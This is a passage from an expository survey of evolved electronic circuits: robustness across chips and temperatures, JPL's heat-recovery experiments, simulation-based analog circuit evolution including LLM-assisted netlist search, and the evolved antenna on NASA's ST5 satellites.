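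Seven factors with two extremes each give 2^7 = 128 combinations, and five chips can cover only five of them at a time. The method therefore works only if a circuit's behavior in the tested conditions predicts its behavior in the rest. This is plausible for temperature, because the tone circuit's frequency limits moved steadily as the chip warmed. A version that worked at both ends of the temperature range would probably have worked in the middle.

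The same approach failed when the untested cases were inputs instead of operating conditions. Gordon and Bentley describe an attempt by Miller and a colleague to evolve a three-bit multiplier from a random sample of its input combinations. Even with a new sample in every generation, the search never produced a multiplier that worked for all inputs. A circuit that works at 20°C and 40°C will probably work at 30°C, but one that gets 3 × 5 right may still get 6 × 7 wrong.

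Thompson and Layzell (2000) repeated the tone task in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, this time with four XC6216 chips and a 6 MHz clock signal that each cell could use or ignore. The chips differed in manufacturer, interface, temperature and power supply, and the 10 by 10 working area was in a different place on each. Silva and Floriano (2009) describe the experiment in detail in *Aplicação de algoritmos evolutivos em circuitos eletrônicos*.

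The search was simpler than in 1996. It kept one circuit instead of a population of 50, and made each variant with three mutations. A mutation picked a cell at random and changed which input one of its internal switches selected. The test tones lasted 100 milliseconds instead of half a second. The fitness of a configuration was its score on the chip where it did worst:

$$F = \min_{c=1,\dots,4} E^c, \qquad E^c = \frac{1}{2T}\left|\sum_{t\in S_1} i^c_t - \sum_{t\in S_{10}} i^c_t\right| - P^c$$

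As in the 1996 formula, $c$ is the chip, $T$ is the number of test tones and $P^c$ is a penalty on a noisy output.

Taking the minimum score keeps a circuit that fails on one chip from winning on its average. A circuit that scores 1 on three chips and 0 on the fourth averages 0.75, which would beat a circuit that scores 0.7 on all four, but its minimum is 0. The drawback is that a mutation that helps only on the other three chips doesn't raise the circuit's fitness, although the search can still keep it as a neutral change.

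The penalty was for spikes too short to affect the average voltage much. A counter recorded how often the output fell from high to low during each tone, and every fall after the first lowered the score. The penalty's weight started at zero, presumably because a useful circuit can be very messy in its early stages, as it was in 1996.

The final circuit worked on all four chips. Its output showed no unwanted transitions over 24 hours, and cooling to −50°C did not disturb it. Its one weakness was that it took a few input cycles to respond to a change of tone, rather than the ideal half cycle. Silva and Floriano don't mention a trial on a chip that wasn't used in the evolution. That would have been the most direct test, because four chips are a small sample of the chips a factory makes.

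### Robustness and unusual physics

This robust circuit appears not to have relied on unusual physics. It used the clock, and a digital simulation reproduced its behavior exactly. Silva and Floriano add that the simulator needed only noise-free binary signals and a delay for each component, with no fine adjustment. The simulator ran more than 60,000 times slower than the chip, so simulating a single test tone would have taken over an hour and a half. Evolving the circuit in simulation would have been hopelessly slow, even though the circuit stayed within the simulator's model.

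The circuit is still strange. Its core is an oscillator of only three cells that behaves differently for the two tones. For one tone, it flips an odd number of times and so doesn't end in the state it started in. On its own, this would make the output constant for one tone and alternate with every cycle of the other. The remaining cells delay the signal that feeds back into the oscillator, which makes the output steady for both. In one cell, the fed-back signal can also change too close to a clock tick, which breaks the timing rules that digital designers follow. Silva and Floriano write that the behavior is still not completely understood.

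Thompson and Layzell's experiment doesn't show that robust circuits have to be digital, because they introduced selection for robustness and a clock at the same time. A 6 MHz quartz clock ticks about 3,000 times in half a cycle of the slower tone and 300 times in half a cycle of the faster one. A search might have used such a steady time reference even without selection for robustness. The 1998 experiment, which started from circuits that had evolved without a clock, suggests that unclocked circuits can become more robust too, but its result, four cases out of five, is weaker.

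Selecting circuits across several chips and temperatures works only against effects that vary among them, so a circuit that relied on a constant unmodeled effect would still be selected. Temperature dependence can also be the goal. In their later survey, Gordon and Bentley describe "polymorphic" circuits, which evolve to do different jobs in different conditions. One might act as an AND gate at one temperature and an OR gate at another.

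### Evolving again in the heat

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory wanted electronics for places where no single design was likely to keep working, such as the surface of Venus, which is hotter than 460°C. It had already used evolution to make circuits tolerate faults, as Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues (2000) describe in *Fault-Tolerant Evolvable Hardware Using Field-Programmable Transistor Arrays*. Stoica, Keymeulen and Zebulum (2001) then reported in *Evolvable hardware solutions for extreme temperature electronics* that a prototype chip recovered its function at 250°C. In simulation, they also evolved AND gates that worked accurately at 320°C, where a conventional design failed.

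*High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues, 2004) describes the approach more fully, using a later chip. The chip had 64 cells, each with 14 transistors and 44 switches, and about 5,000 bits configured the array. The switches could also open partway and act as resistors. A separate processor ran the genetic algorithm.

The researchers evolved each circuit at room temperature and then heated the chip with a jet of hot air until the circuit stopped working properly. They ran the search again at that temperature, so the new circuit could use the transistors as they behaved in the heat.

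| Circuit | Cells evolved | Temperature | Result of the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-wave rectifier, which passes half of each cycle | 2 | 280°C | function recovered, slightly less accurate |
| Amplifier with a gain of 2 | 3, around a conventional amplifier | 245°C | function recovered |
| Low-pass filter | 10 | 230°C | function partly recovered |

The rectifier's error score was the sum of the differences between its actual and desired outputs. Random starting circuits had an average error of about 100,000. The best circuit reached about 4,500 at room temperature and about 6,000 in the heat.

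The filter had to pass a 1 kHz tone and block a 10 kHz one. At room temperature, it passed the lower tone about 5.4 times as strongly as the higher one. At 230°C, this ratio dropped to 1.6, and the lower tone came out at only a quarter of its original amplitude. The second search restored the lower tone to full strength but raised the ratio only to 2.2, so the circuit was still a poor filter.

Many of the laboratory's tests took less than 2 milliseconds per candidate, so a run of 100 to 200 generations could finish in about 20 seconds. Tests can be this short because the signals are fast, with a 2 kHz wave completing four cycles in 2 milliseconds.

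Recovery was impossible above 280°C. Parasitic currents made the switches act as fixed resistors whatever the control voltage, so changing the bits no longer changed the circuit. Venus is far hotter than that, and Keymeulen and colleagues suggest combining evolution with other materials, such as silicon carbide. They also point out that a chip that works at a given temperature may not last long at that temperature.

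The processor that ran the genetic algorithm stayed at room temperature. On a spacecraft it might be exposed to the same heat as the circuit it was supposed to repair. Keymeulen and colleagues mention that engineers could instead find good configurations for different temperatures before launch and store them in memory. The device would then switch between them rather than search during the mission, but this helps only with conditions the engineers foresaw.

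### Adjusting each chip in the factory

The Japanese work on tuning mobile phone filters also fits a circuit to one chip rather than to every chip. Two filters of the same model end up with different settings but nearly the same behavior.

Japanese researchers also used genetic algorithms to adjust clock timing. Suppose data passes through two blocks of logic, with registers before, between and after them, and on a particular chip the first block needs 11 nanoseconds and the second needs 8. A 10-nanosecond clock is too fast for the first block. But if the clock signal reaches the middle register 1 nanosecond late, the first block gets 11 nanoseconds and the second still gets 9, so both finish in time. Adjustable delays in the clock lines make this possible. On a large chip the delays affect one another, and the best settings depend on that chip's manufacturing variations, so a search is useful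 for finding them.

A factory is a much easier setting for evolution than a failing spacecraft. Engineers can measure each chip with accurate instruments, take their time, and discard any chip that the search fails to correct. The adjustment corrects the differences present when the chip leaves the factory, but somebody has to tune the chip again to correct for later changes due to temperature or aging.

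Evolution can also adapt a device to differences between people. Gordon and Bentley describe a controller for a prosthetic hand that learns to recognize the electrical signals from its user's arm muscles. The genetic algorithm runs on the same chip as the circuit it configures.

### Can the search be trusted, and will it finish in time?

A second search needs an accurate score, but the equipment that provides it may be failing too. Suppose the circuit that measures an amplifier's output also gets hot and reads 10 percent low. A search for a gain of 2 will then settle on a true gain of about 2.2 and score it as perfect. The laboratory experiments avoided this problem because they heated only the chip under test. Higuchi's group avoided it by evolving a backup robot controller that learned by example from the main controller while the main controller still worked.

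The search also has to try many bad candidates on the real device. This loses some data if the circuit processes sensor readings, but it could be disastrous if the circuit steers a spacecraft. Gordon and Bentley cite Adrian Stoica and colleagues at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory as saying that critical control systems can't realistically evolve during a mission, because nobody has a way to validate the results. Stoica's group concentrated on sensors instead.

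Greenwood, in *On the Practicality of Using Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method*, adds that a recovery method must be certain to finish before a deadline, because a system can tolerate a fault only for a limited time. If a fault makes the hardware overheat and it can survive that for five minutes, a repair that takes ten minutes is useless.

In his main example, a reconfigurable analog chip helps point a satellite's antenna, and a genetic algorithm has to correct for aging. Each candidate takes 3.8 milliseconds to load and 625 milliseconds to test, because the test has to wait for the control system to respond. With 100 candidates and 500 generations, the search takes

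$$100 \times 500 \times 0.6288\ \text{s} = 31{,}440\ \text{s} \approx 8.7\ \text{hours}$$

Greenwood gives the number of candidates as 500,000, but his result of 8.7 hours matches 50,000. The satellite may miss one communication session but not two in a row. If the fault appears just before a session, 8.7 hours is short enough when sessions are 10 hours apart but too long when they are 6 hours apart.

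A faster chip would save little time because testing takes up almost all of it. The laboratory's transistor array loads in 0.008 milliseconds, but using it here would save only about three minutes. Greenwood notes that some control systems need two minutes to settle. At that rate, 50,000 tests would take more than two months, so the 20-second searches at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory can't be used to estimate how long a search would take for a slow mechanical system.

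Greenwood wants engineers to work out the possible faults and their deadlines in advance, and to compare the search time with those deadlines. This is necessary but doesn't give the guarantee he asks for. Capping the number of generations limits the running time, but a random search may reach the cap without finding a working circuit. Starting from a saved population could improve the odds. Layzell found that when a fault disabled the best circuit, another member of the population sometimes still worked. In these populations, unused parts of the genotypes preserved an earlier and quite different design.

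### Training a repair rule in advance

Evolutionary search has to start again for every circuit and every fault. Barylli, Béna and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Organising Digital Circuits*, instead train a neural network beforehand to make repairs. Each gate is a lookup table with four inputs, and all the gates share the network as their update rule. At each step, a gate receives information from the gates it is wired to and adjusts the 16 entries in its own table, while the wiring stays fixed.

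During training, the table entries can take any value between 0 and 1, so the researchers can calculate how a small change to the rule would affect the circuit's errors. They couldn't do this if each entry had to be either 0 or 1. Once the rule is trained, they can repair a circuit by applying the rule repeatedly, with no population or selection.

The researchers tested the rule on simulated circuits of a few hundred gates. The circuits had to reverse the order of 12 bits, add two 6-bit numbers or multiply them. In the most successful tests, they started with perfect addition circuits and corrupted the tables of randomly chosen gates, much as radiation can flip bits in an FPGA's memory. They had trained the rule with 40 damaged gates at a time, but it restored more than 99.99 percent of the output bits even when the damage was up to five times as large. This took 26 steps, compared with 300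 for a conventional optimizer with access to the whole circuit. The repaired circuits usually had different tables from the originals but computed the same function.

Permanent damage was harder to repair because a dead gate can't be rewritten, so other gates have to take over its function. After the researchers destroyed 10 percent of the gates at once, the share of correct output bits recovered to about 97 percent. If the errors were independent, about three in ten 12-bit answers would still contain at least one wrong bit. For multiplication, the rule reached only 84 percent accuracy, even in undamaged circuits it had built from scratch.

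A rule trained on one wiring diagram learns that particular circuit. When Barylli and colleagues gave every circuit a different random wiring, the rule learned to reverse bits but not to add or multiply reliably. It also needed an error signal at each output gate, from comparing the output with the correct answer. A device in the field would need a source of those answers, so this version has the same scoring problem as evolution.

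The approach avoids the long searches that worried Greenwood. However, Barylli and colleagues call their results a proof of principle, and commercial FPGAs have thousands to millions of lookup tables. Their simulated gates could fail only by having wrong table entries or by not working at all. They did not test the rule on gates whose delays drift with temperature, which is how the tone circuit went wrong.

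## Analog circuits evolved in simulation

Barylli and colleagues tested their repair rule only on simulated gates, and much of the research on evolving analog circuits was also done entirely in simulation. An experimenter can read every voltage inside a simulated circuit. The circuit can't depend on a physical effect that the simulator leaves out, but it can depend on the simulator's errors.

### Why analog circuits were a natural target

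Since the mid-1980s, digital designers have had software that turns a description of a function into gates. McConaghy and Gielen explain in *Genetic Programming in Industrial Analog CAD* that analog designers had nothing comparable in 2005. Companies had tools that adjusted component values, but a person still had to choose the components and how to connect them (the topology).

In an analog circuit the exact voltages matter, so the components affect one another continuously and a designer can't treat a transistor as a switch. Gordon and Bentley write that analog design also has no formal methods of abstraction and needs more expert knowledge than logic design. But an evolutionary search needs only a measure of how well a circuit works, which is usually easy to get for a filter or an amplifier.

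### Growing a circuit from a wire

John Koza's method, genetic programming, evolves programs instead of strings of bits. Each program is a tree of instructions for building a circuit. Construction usually starts from a single modifiable wire between a signal source and a load.

Suppose the source supplies 2 volts through a 1,000-ohm resistor, and the load is another 1,000 ohms. A simplified program might build a filter as follows:

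1. The instruction at the root of the tree splits the wire in the middle and runs a new wire from the split to ground. There are now three wires, and the root has one branch for each.
2. The branch for the wire on the source's side replaces it with an inductor. A small arithmetic expression further down the branch sets its value, here 0.1 henries.
3. The branch for the new wire replaces it with a capacitor of 0.1 microfarads.
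4. The last branch leaves its wire alone.

The result is a low-pass filter, because the inductor impedes high-frequency signals and the capacitor diverts them to ground. To recombine two programs, the algorithm swaps a branch of one tree for a branch of the other, which can move a whole working section of a circuit. The trees can also grow, so the experimenter doesn't have to decide in advance how many components a circuit needs.

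The circuit simulator SPICE tests each finished circuit. It uses a mathematical model of each component to relate currents to voltages, and solves for the voltages at which the currents into every junction add up to zero.

Suppose the filter should pass a 1 kHz tone at 1 volt and block a 10 kHz tone completely, with an allowed error of 0.03 volts for the lower tone and 0.1 volts for the higher one. A simple error score is

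$$E = \sum_i w_i\,|V_i - T_i|$$

Here $V_i$ is the output for tone $i$, $T_i$ is the target, and the weight $w_i$ is 1 if the error is within the allowed range and 10 if it isn't. Koza's group scored its filters by a similar rule at many more frequencies.

| Circuit | Output at 1 kHz | Output at 10 kHz | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain wire | 1.00 V | 1.00 V | 10 |
| Capacitor to ground | 0.95 V | 0.30 V | 3.5 |
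| Inductor and capacitor | 0.98 V | 0.05 V | 0.07 |

The capacitor alone misses both targets but still scores much better than the wire, so selection can favor it before an inductor appears.

An amplifier is harder to score. *Toward Automated Design of Industrial-Strength Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, by Koza, Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a score that gives equal weight to gain, distortion and bias (an unwanted constant voltage at the output). A plain wire adds no distortion or bias, so it immediately scores very well on two of the three. Almost any single change to the wire makes the score worse, so the search may never find a circuit that amplifies. The tone experiment had the same problem with circuits that copied their input, until Thompson adjusted the constants in his formula.

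### Patents and computing time

By the early 2000s, genetic programming had produced designs that infringed, improved on or duplicated the function of 21 patented inventions, by Koza and colleagues' count. Some were controllers or mathematical algorithms, but many were circuits, including a ladder-shaped filter that George Campbell had patented in 1917. Six of the patents, all for analog circuits, dated from after 2000. All 11 of the group's full runs on those six problems produced a satisfactory circuit.

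The most powerful machine the group used had 1,000 Pentium II processors, and its runs in those years lasted 3.4 days on average. A single processor would have taken more than nine years to complete such a run. In 1987, the method could solve only toy problems. Faster computers had extended what it could do since then, and Koza and colleagues expected this to continue.

McConaghy and Gielen doubted that faster computers would be enough. A patent shows that a design is original, but a manufacturer also needs nearly every copy of a chip to work. They assumed that a difficult run tries 100 million designs and tests each under 8 combinations of temperature and supply voltage, with 10 random samples of manufacturing variation. A simulation takes a minute, or ten if it includes the parasitic effects of the chip's layout. On 1,000 computers, the run would take

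$$\frac{10^8 \times 8 \times 10 \times 10\ \text{minutes}}{1000} = 8 \times 10^7\ \text{minutes} \approx 152\ \text{years}$$

They also argued that newer chips need more detailed simulation, which cancels some of the benefit of faster computers. For example, modeling the noise that travels through the silicon took 30 minutes on four processors.

The estimate assumes that every candidate gets the full set of tests. A search can save most of this time by giving poor candidates a short test and reserving the full set for the best ones. McConaghy and Gielen themselves thought better algorithms could solve the problem, but they wrote that in 2005 nobody in industry was using genetic programming to design topologies.

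### Circuits that only a simulator could run

Koza's group evolved circuits that nobody could build because they relied on extremely high currents. These circuits are the best-documented case of evolution exploiting a simulator. Koza and colleagues acknowledge that none of their earlier runs removed circuits that drew enormous currents, or even circuits with no connection to the input, the output or the power supply. They had deliberately used as little engineering knowledge as possible, to show what the search could do without it.

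Nothing in a simulator with idealized parts rules out such a circuit. A 15-volt supply connected across a hundredth of an ohm delivers 1,500 amps and 22.5 kilowatts. That would destroy a real chip almost instantly, but the simulator only calculates the voltages. This is the reverse of the tone circuit, which used a physical effect missing from the model.

Koza and colleagues later severely penalized circuits that drew too much current. McConaghy and Gielen describe other designs that score well but are useless, such as circuits with too many long, narrow transistors. An engineer can exclude these by limiting the ratio of width to length, but must first notice the problem and then repeat the run. SPICE's transistor models also have known inaccuracies, especially where a transistor passes between operating modes. Human designers avoid those conditions, but nothing keeps a search away from them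 unless the score penalizes them.

### Gates that passed incomplete tests

A circuit can also fail because its tests were too narrow, even if the simulator is accurate. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues describe three logic gates from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that failed this way, and the changes they made to the tests.

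One was a NAND gate, which should output 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It worked when its inputs changed every few microseconds but gave wrong outputs when they changed over seconds. Some of the laboratory's evolved gates worked only if their inputs switched before stored charge drained away. An engineer would assume that a logic gate should also work with slowly changing inputs, but the fitness function did not require it. The remedy was to simulate a longer period while keeping the time steps short.

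An OR gate had the opposite problem. During evolution, the test applied the inputs 00, 10, 01 and 11 in that order, so the output had to rise once and never fall. The researchers later used a seven-step test that returned the inputs to 00 after each of the other combinations, and the output fell very slowly.

The third circuit, an AND gate, worked when driving a fixed capacitor but gave a weaker output when driving a copy of itself, because its inputs were wired to transistor terminals that draw current from the preceding circuit. Testing each candidate with a copy of itself as the load would have revealed the problem, but the researchers found it quicker to allow inputs only at a transistor's gate terminal, which draws almost no steady current. This restriction made the search for gates that could drive one another almost ten times faster.

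In all three cases, the simulator correctly predicted the failure once someone ran the right test, so a better transistor model would not have helped.

### An evolved circuit made in silicon

Using these lessons, Stoica and colleagues evolved a gate that acts as a NOR gate on a 1.8-volt supply and as a NAND gate on a 3.3-volt one. No conventional design existed for such a gate. It has six transistors, fewer than a design that contains separate NOR and NAND gates and switches between them.

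Most of the group's runs used 40 candidates for 400 generations, or about 16,000 tests, which was a small search by Koza's standards. Each gene specified a transistor's type, size and connections, and circuits could grow from three or four transistors to as many as 30. To save time, the researchers scored candidates with a simplified transistor model and used the manufacturer's full model only on the final circuit.

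They then had the gate manufactured, and its measured behavior agreed very well with the simulation. Stoica and colleagues call it the first custom chip with a topology designed by evolution. In simulation the gate also worked under conditions that had not been part of its evolution: temperatures from −20°C to 200°C, a supply voltage 10 percent too high or too low, and transistors from another manufacturing process.

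The gate shows that a circuit evolved in simulation can work in silicon without being fragile. It is weaker evidence for larger circuits, because a logic gate has large noise margins and this one only had to be correct at 1 kHz during evolution, far below the speed its transistors could reach. The researchers expected their simplified model to be inadequate for circuits that operate near the limits of performance.

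### Scoring in simulation and on hardware

Some of the laboratory's other circuits evolved in simulation but failed on a programmable chip, while others evolved on the chip but behaved differently in simulation. Stoica (2000) attributed both problems to differences between the models and the hardware and to limitations of the simulator and the test equipment.

His remedy was "mixtrinsic" evolution, which uses both the simulator and the chip to score candidates. In one version, each candidate runs on both and receives a combined score. Another version needs only one test per candidate. It assigns each candidate to the simulator or the chip at random and relies on its descendants being tested on both over time. If the odds are even, a design that works only in simulation has a 1 in 32 chance of going five generations in a row without being tested on the chip.

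The approach makes an evolved circuit easier to analyze, because the circuit should behave the same way in the simulator and on the chip. It also discards any circuit that depends on an effect missing from the simulator, even if that effect is real and steady. It would have eliminated the tone circuit, which never distinguished the tones in simulation. Researchers looking for new uses of physics would therefore have little reason to use the approach.

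Stoica and colleagues later extended the idea to mixtures of software models, such as models of several manufacturing processes. This is useful for custom chips, which can't be tested until they are manufactured. A circuit evolved this way is less likely to depend on an error in one model, though it can still depend on an error they all share.

Speed often decides whether a search runs in simulation or on a chip. In *Evolvable Hardware*, Stoica gives the example of a converter that takes 100,000 readings a second. A chip produces the converter's output in 10 microseconds, while a SPICE simulation takes at least a second. Small circuits are quicker to simulate. Stoica's own runs tested 128 candidates for 400 generations in about 15 minutes on 16 processors, or roughly 0.3 seconds of processor time per test. The circuits were for fuzzy logic, which allows values between 0 and 1. Their average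 error was 3.6 to 9 percent when evolved in simulation and up to 11.6 percent when evolved on a chip.

### Larger building blocks on a real chip

Researchers at MIT tried to get the speed of hardware while keeping the evolved circuits readable. *GPIC*, by Terry, Marcus and colleagues, describes their system, which evolved circuits on a commercial analog chip that cost about $300. The system connected the chip's ready-made blocks, such as amplifiers, adders, filters and integrators, rather than individual transistors. Genetic programming chose the blocks and their connections, while a separate optimizer set the blocks' numerical values.

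*Evolving Circuits on a Field Programmable Analog Array Using Genetic Programming* (Terry, 2005) explains this compromise. SPICE simulation keeps the search within well-modeled behavior, but it is slow. Evolving on hardware is faster, but the resulting circuit often works only on the chip where it evolved. Using larger blocks gives the search much less access to the quirks of individual transistors, and the chip's manufacturer had designed the blocks to be insensitive to parasitic effects.

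The group evolved a controller for a simple test system, and every run produced one that scored well. They tested the circuits with a more complicated signal than the usual single step, because otherwise evolution could have produced a circuit that ignored its input and simply generated the desired output. This precaution is more general than Layzell's 60 Hz limit, which excluded only one outside signal.

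Loading a circuit took about a second because the group had to send it through the manufacturer's design software. Stoica estimated that a SPICE simulation takes about as long, so most of the speed advantage was lost.

### Searches in 2026

*SPECS* succeeds more often than earlier methods on standard problems in which a circuit must output the square, cube, square root or cube root of its input voltage. It starts with single components and adds more over time. It also sorts circuits into "species" by similarity, and they compete mostly within their own species, so a new topology has time to improve before it competes with the best older ones.

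The error score is measured at 21 input voltages and uses the same weights as the filter example, 1 within the allowed range and 10 outside it. A circuit succeeds if all 21 outputs are within 5 percent of the largest correct output. Each run used 400 candidates at a time and three million simulations in total. The table compares the success rate over 50 runs with that of the strongest earlier method, ACID-MGE.

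| Function | Allowed error | *SPECS* | ACID-MGE | Components in best *SPECS* circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3.1 mV | 100% | 84% | 45 |
| Square root | 35 mV | 90% | 66% | 49 |
| Cube | 0.8 mV | 92% | 84% | 48 |
| Cube root | 31 mV | 100% | 22% | 48 |

Nobody built these circuits, and there are reasons to doubt they would work as simulated. The tests did not vary the temperature. The input voltage of a conducting bipolar transistor, the type used here, falls by about 2 millivolts per degree, so one degree of warming could push the cube circuit's error past the allowed limit unless the rest of the circuit canceled the change. The simulator's default transistor model also omits the internal resistance and capacitance of real transistors. Resistors could have any value from 1 ohm to a billion ohms, specified to a tenth of an ohm, although Koza and colleagues had already pointed out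 that practical circuits need values within a range of about a thousand to one.

*Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues, 2026) used more realistic tests. Its search evolves netlists, the text files that list a circuit's components and connections. In about one step in seven, a language model reads three of the best netlists so far and proposes a new one. Crossover, mutation and a simplifying step produce the rest, and SPICE scores every candidate.

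The circuits had to identify the species of an iris from four measurements of its flower, each supplied as a voltage. Each circuit had one output for each of three species, and its answer was the species whose output had the highest voltage. Half of the score was the share of correct answers and half was how close the outputs came to their ideal voltages, with deductions for each transistor and for breaking wiring rules. One rule allowed inputs only at gate terminals, as in the work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

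The researchers used transistor models for a real manufacturing process and averaged the score over 17 combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature. They did this partly to keep circuits from exploiting idealized models. Averaging should help with effects that differ between the combinations, but it could still miss an error present in all 17.

Over nine runs of 131,072 candidates each, adding the language model raised the median score from 0.747 to 0.810. The circuit that did best on a separate set of flowers classified 93.3 percent of the test flowers (28 of 30) correctly under normal conditions and averaged 85.9 percent over all 17 combinations. In a separate comparison, a language model did worse alone than as part of the search, with a median of 0.619 against 0.689 after the same number of candidates. The largest models tested have 27 billion parameters, which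 is fairly small, so this result is weak evidence of how well the strongest models would do alone.

Uhlich and colleagues didn't build their circuits either. Their best one fits in a small diagram, which shows that it uses only petal length and width, the measurements that earlier analyses had found most informative. The *SPECS* circuits are much larger. Their diagrams are public, but the researchers don't explain how the 45 to 49 components compute a square or a cube root. An engineer could work this out more easily than Thompson and Layzell could analyze the tone circuit, because the simulator gives every internal voltage and contains no unknown effects.

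Chip designers would probably want that explanation before using such a circuit. McConaghy and Gielen write that designers prefer topologies that have already worked in several generations of chips, because a faulty one can require replacing manufacturing masks that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. To trust an evolved topology, designers would want formulas for its behavior and a working chip.

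## The evolved antenna on NASA's ST5 spacecraft

On 22 March 2006, a Pegasus XL rocket carried three small NASA satellites into orbit, each with an antenna that a genetic algorithm had designed in a simulator. The mission, Space Technology 5 (ST5), was a three-month trial of new spacecraft technology. The antenna is a few centimeters of wire, and SpaceRef's *'Borg' Computer Collective Designs NASA Space Antenna* compares it to a bent paperclip.

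The evolution was extrinsic, meaning that candidate designs were tested in simulation, so the search could not exploit physics that the simulator left out. Engineers could compute the antenna's behavior and then check it by measurement, but nobody can give a separate reason for each bend.

### What the antenna had to do

An antenna's gain in a given direction is the ratio of its signal strength there to the strength it would have if the antenna spread the same power evenly in all directions. In decibels, a gain of 0 means the two are equal, 3 means the antenna's signal is about twice as strong, and −5 means it is about a third as strong. A wire can't amplify the signal, so more gain in one direction means less in others. The beam width is the range of angles over which the gain stays high enough to be useful.

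In a circularly polarized wave, the electric field turns like a corkscrew as the wave travels. This suits spinning satellites like ST5's. If the field stayed in one plane, that plane would turn with the satellite, and a ground antenna set for one plane would lose the signal twice per turn.

Impedance match concerns the junction between the antenna and its cable. A mismatch reflects part of the signal back down the cable, where it strengthens the outgoing wave at some points and weakens it at others. The voltage standing wave ratio, or VSWR, is the highest voltage along the cable divided by the lowest, and a perfect match gives 1. The reflected share of the power is

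$$\left(\frac{\text{VSWR}-1}{\text{VSWR}+1}\right)^2$$

so a VSWR of 1.2 wastes 0.8 percent of the power and a VSWR of 1.5 wastes 4 percent.

*Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) gives the original requirements. Angles are measured from the antenna's axis, so 0° is straight out from the satellite's deck and 90° is level with it. The "c" in dBic means the comparison is with a circularly polarized wave.

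| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Transmit frequency | 8,470 MHz |
| Receive frequency | 7,209.125 MHz |
| VSWR | below 1.2 transmitting, below 1.5 receiving |
| Gain | at least 0 dBic from 40° to 80°, all the way around |
| Size | less than 15.24 cm high and 15.24 cm across |
| Mass | less than 165 g |

The band from 40° to 80° contains about 30 percent of all directions, so an antenna could meet the gain requirement by sending only 30 percent of its power there. But it is difficult to spread that power evenly, with the right polarization, at two frequencies 17 percent apart.

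### Two ways to encode a bent wire

Lohn and colleagues drew on their experience with wire antennas and restricted the search to four identical arms around a central feed wire, each turned 90 degrees from the next. They evolved one arm, and the program copied it to make the other three. The group wrote two genetic algorithms, each with a different way of encoding the arm.

In the first, the genotype is a tree of construction commands, as in Koza's genetic programming. The commands act on a current position and direction. "Forward" adds a straight wire of a given length and radius and moves the position to its far end. Three "rotate" commands turn the direction about the x, y or z axis. A branch in the tree produces a branch in the wire.

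The following sequence builds a simple arm, with the axes fixed in space. The feed wire runs 0.4 cm straight up from the deck.

| Commands | Direction of the new wire | Its end (x, y, z), in cm |
|---|---|---|
| feed wire | up | 0, 0, 0.4 |
| rotate-y 90°, forward 1.0 | along x | 1.0, 0, 0.4 |
| rotate-z 90°, forward 0.5 | along y | 1.0, 0.5, 0.4 |
| rotate-x 90°, forward 0.7 | up | 1.0, 0.5, 1.1 |

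If a mutation changed the rotation about z from 90 to 45 degrees, every wire after that rotation would move. The third wire would point diagonally, and the fourth would start from a different place and lean over instead of standing upright.

The second algorithm did not allow branches and stored the coordinates of each corner directly, so an arm of four segments took 12 numbers. Mutating one number moves one corner and affects only the wires that meet there. This makes small adjustments easier, but the experimenter has to choose the number of segments in advance.

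### How the simulator scored a design

A program called NEC4 calculated the performance of every candidate. Programs of this type divide the wire into short segments and solve for the current in each:

$$\sum_n Z_{mn} I_n = V_m$$

Here $I_n$ is the current in segment $n$, $Z_{mn}$ is how strongly that current affects segment $m$, and $V_m$ is the voltage applied to segment $m$, which is zero everywhere except at the feed. Adding the fields from all the currents gives the gain in any direction. Calculations that treat the whole device at once are quick for a few centimeters of wire, although chip designers avoid them.

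For the branching algorithm, Lohn and colleagues multiplied three numbers together, and a lower product was better:

$$F = V \times G \times O$$

$V$ is the product of the VSWRs at the two frequencies, with an extra penalty for values above 1.15 transmitting or 1.25 receiving. These thresholds are stricter than the requirements. Any value below 1.1 counts as 1.1, so the search gains nothing by going lower. The other two factors are

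$$G = 1 + 0.1\sum_{i,j}\max(0,\;0.5 - g_{ij}), \qquad O = 1 + 0.1\,N$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the gain in dBic in each of about 800 directions between 40° and 90° from the axis, and $N$ is the number of those directions with a gain below 0.01 dBic. The target of 0.5 dBic left some room for errors in the simulation.

The best possible score is 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. If the gain falls to −0.5 dBic in a single direction, $G$ and $O$ both rise to 1.1 and the score worsens to about 1.46, even if the average gain is high.

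The non-branching algorithm used a simpler score. For every direction between 40° and 80° where the gain fell below 3 dBic, it squared the shortfall, then added up the results for both frequencies. The score did not include the impedance match.

To allow for manufacturing error, the branching algorithm also evaluated each design several times with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. This resembles Thompson and Layzell's worst-chip rule, except that the imperfect copies existed only in the simulator. At 8,470 MHz the wavelength is 3.5 cm, so a one-millimeter error in the length of a wire shifts the signal's phase by about 10 degrees. Lohn and colleagues report that designs evolved with these random changes also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

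The score did not account for structures near the antenna. Linden had previously evolved antennas with the surrounding structures included in the simulation, but the ST5 satellite was 54 cm across, or 13 to 15 wavelengths, and simulating all of it for every candidate would have taken too long. The simulator instead treated the deck as an infinite flat sheet of metal. The group then reanalyzed the finished designs on a sheet with the size and shape of the real deck.

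### The first antennas and the contractor's helix

According to SpaceRef, 80 personal computers took about 10 hours to produce the initial design. The group built the best antenna from each algorithm. The branching antenna, ST5-3-10, has what Lohn and colleagues call an "organic-looking structure" that expert designers would probably not have produced. Its genotype contained runs of up to a dozen rotations where two would have been enough.

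The researchers tested this antenna at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in an anechoic chamber, a room whose walls absorb radio waves. They described it as fully compliant with the requirements, although the measured VSWR was slightly above the limits. They attributed the excess to a mismatch in the test equipment and predicted that the antenna would comply once they corrected the mismatch.

Meanwhile, the Physical Science Laboratory at New Mexico State University had won the contract for the mission's antennas and used conventional methods to design a quadrifilar helix, an antenna with four wires wound around a common axis. Lohn, Hornby and Linden (2008), in *Human-competitive evolved antennas*, call the parallel work fortunate because it provided a comparison with experts working on the same problem.

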